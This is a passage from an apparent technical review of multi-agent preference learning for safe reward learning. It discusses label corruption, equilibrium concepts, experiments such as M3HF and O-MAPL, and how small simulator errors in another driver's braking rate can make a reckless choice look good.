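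If only a handful of clips show a certain kind of crash, their labels may look as if an attacker changed them, because they disagree with what the model has learned from the other data. A method that treats poorly fitting samples as suspect could then discard the labels that warn of the crash. The condition that coverage must exceed ε by a wide margin reflects the same problem, since an attacker who can change 1% of the data can erase any danger that appears in less than 1% of it.

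Finding a Nash equilibrium is also too slow to be practical. Nika and colleagues therefore give a faster algorithm for a looser goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium. The agents may then coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do with a traffic light, and none can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. The guarantee depends on ε in the same way. However, some agents have no shared signal, such as two people who meet in a corridor.

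*M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested bad feedback in a grid version of Overcooked with three cooks. In up to five rounds, people watched videos of the cooks and wrote comments, such as that the red cook should fetch the onion. A language model turned each comment into an extra reward, in this case for moving closer to the onion. When every comment was a false report that the cooks had succeeded and had nothing to improve, the cooks did only slightly worse than those trained without feedback.

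This is encouraging, but false praise is a mild error because it doesn't direct anyone to do something harmful. The method also has a safeguard that a safe reward learner can't use. After each round, it checks whether the agents now score better on the game's true reward, and if they don't, it reduces the weight of the latest comment. In safe reward learning, nobody has the true reward, and the check would require the agents to act on the bad advice.

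### Closer to physics, but still on one team

*O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) came closer to realistic physics by testing preference learning on three simulated bodies in MuJoCo, with several agents each controlling some of the joints. The method uses preferences between 1,000 pairs of recordings to estimate directly how good each action is in the long run, without a reward model. It beat the four methods it was compared with by 25% on the one-legged Hopper and by about 2% on the other two bodies.

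The physics here includes contact with the ground, but the agents share one body and one goal, as in Safety-Gymnasium. Because there is no reward model, designers also have nothing to inspect for mistakes about danger before they train a policy.

People didn't label these clips either. Bui and colleagues note that no human-labelled preference datasets existed for multi-agent reinforcement learning, so they used a rule that prefers the recording from the more skilled agents. For their other test, the strategy game StarCraft II, they also used GPT-4o to label clips. Policies trained on its labels won more often in most scenarios than those trained on the rule's labels. They couldn't use GPT-4o for the MuJoCo bodies because the recorded states didn't contain information it could interpret.

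*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method in which each agent has its own teacher. In the idealised version, the program changes only one agent's policy at a time and asks that agent's teacher to compare the results. Unilateral coverage requires exactly these comparisons. If the teacher prefers the new policy, the agent keeps it. When no teacher prefers any further change, the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

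The proof assumes that a teacher prefers a change only if it is good for the whole team. Without this assumption, the procedure can make everyone worse off. In the 2×2 game with x = 3, suppose both players start at (A, A), where each gets 2. The first player's teacher approves a switch to B because it raises that player's reward to 3. The second player now gets 0, so their teacher approves the same switch, which leaves both players with 1. Neither teacher made a mistake and the result is an equilibrium, so reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good or safe outcome.

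Mu and colleagues also built a practical version that learns a reward model for each agent and adds the models together. It did about as well as training on the true reward in three particle-world games, including Spread and Reference, and on a simulated phone production line. They used hand-written rules in place of the teachers.

*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) applies preference learning to teams of language models. It compares the current team's behaviour with that of earlier versions or other models, and collects new comparisons as the team improves. None of these experiments combines human preferences, conflicting goals and a 3D world. The agents in Spread, Tag and Reference are discs on a plane, they choose from a short list of moves, and nothing in these environments breaks.

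### The driver who doesn't brake

Collecting data with unilateral coverage is dangerous on real roads. Suppose everyone brakes for a car that is already on a narrow bridge. To establish that this is an equilibrium, a learner needs data on what happens to a driver who doesn't brake while everyone else behaves normally. Careful drivers never produce that data, and nobody should stage it with real cars, so the clips have to come from a simulator, as in ReQueST.

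The learner only needs to know that the deviation is worse, not how much worse. In the 2×2 game, for example, (A, A) remains an equilibrium for any x below 2. A crude clip is therefore enough if it clearly shows a crash and a person marks it as unsafe.

The harder cases are deviations that benefit an agent if another gives way. In the 2×2 game, neither player can react to a deviation because both have already moved. On a road, the other drivers keep the same policies when one driver deviates, but their actions change because a policy specifies how to respond. The simulator therefore has to predict their responses to behaviour that is almost absent from recordings of orderly traffic.

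Suppose two cars approach the bridge from opposite ends. A driver who waits gets 0, one who drives on and gets through gets 1, and a crash costs 100. If the oncoming driver brakes with probability q, driving on is worth

q · 1 − (1 − q) · 100

This is positive only if q is above about 99%. If the simulated driver brakes 99.5% of the time, driving on appears to be worth about 0.5, and a planner will choose it. If real drivers brake 95% of the time, driving on is actually worth about −4. An error of 4.5 percentage points in the simulated driver's braking rate is therefore enough to make a reckless choice look good.

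More feedback about the clips wouldn't reveal the error, because it could exist even if people labeled every clip correctly. The theory also requires preferences from every agent, including the oncoming driver, who hasn't agreed to compare clips. Somebody would have to guess what that driver wants, and the guess would affect which policies look like an equilibrium.
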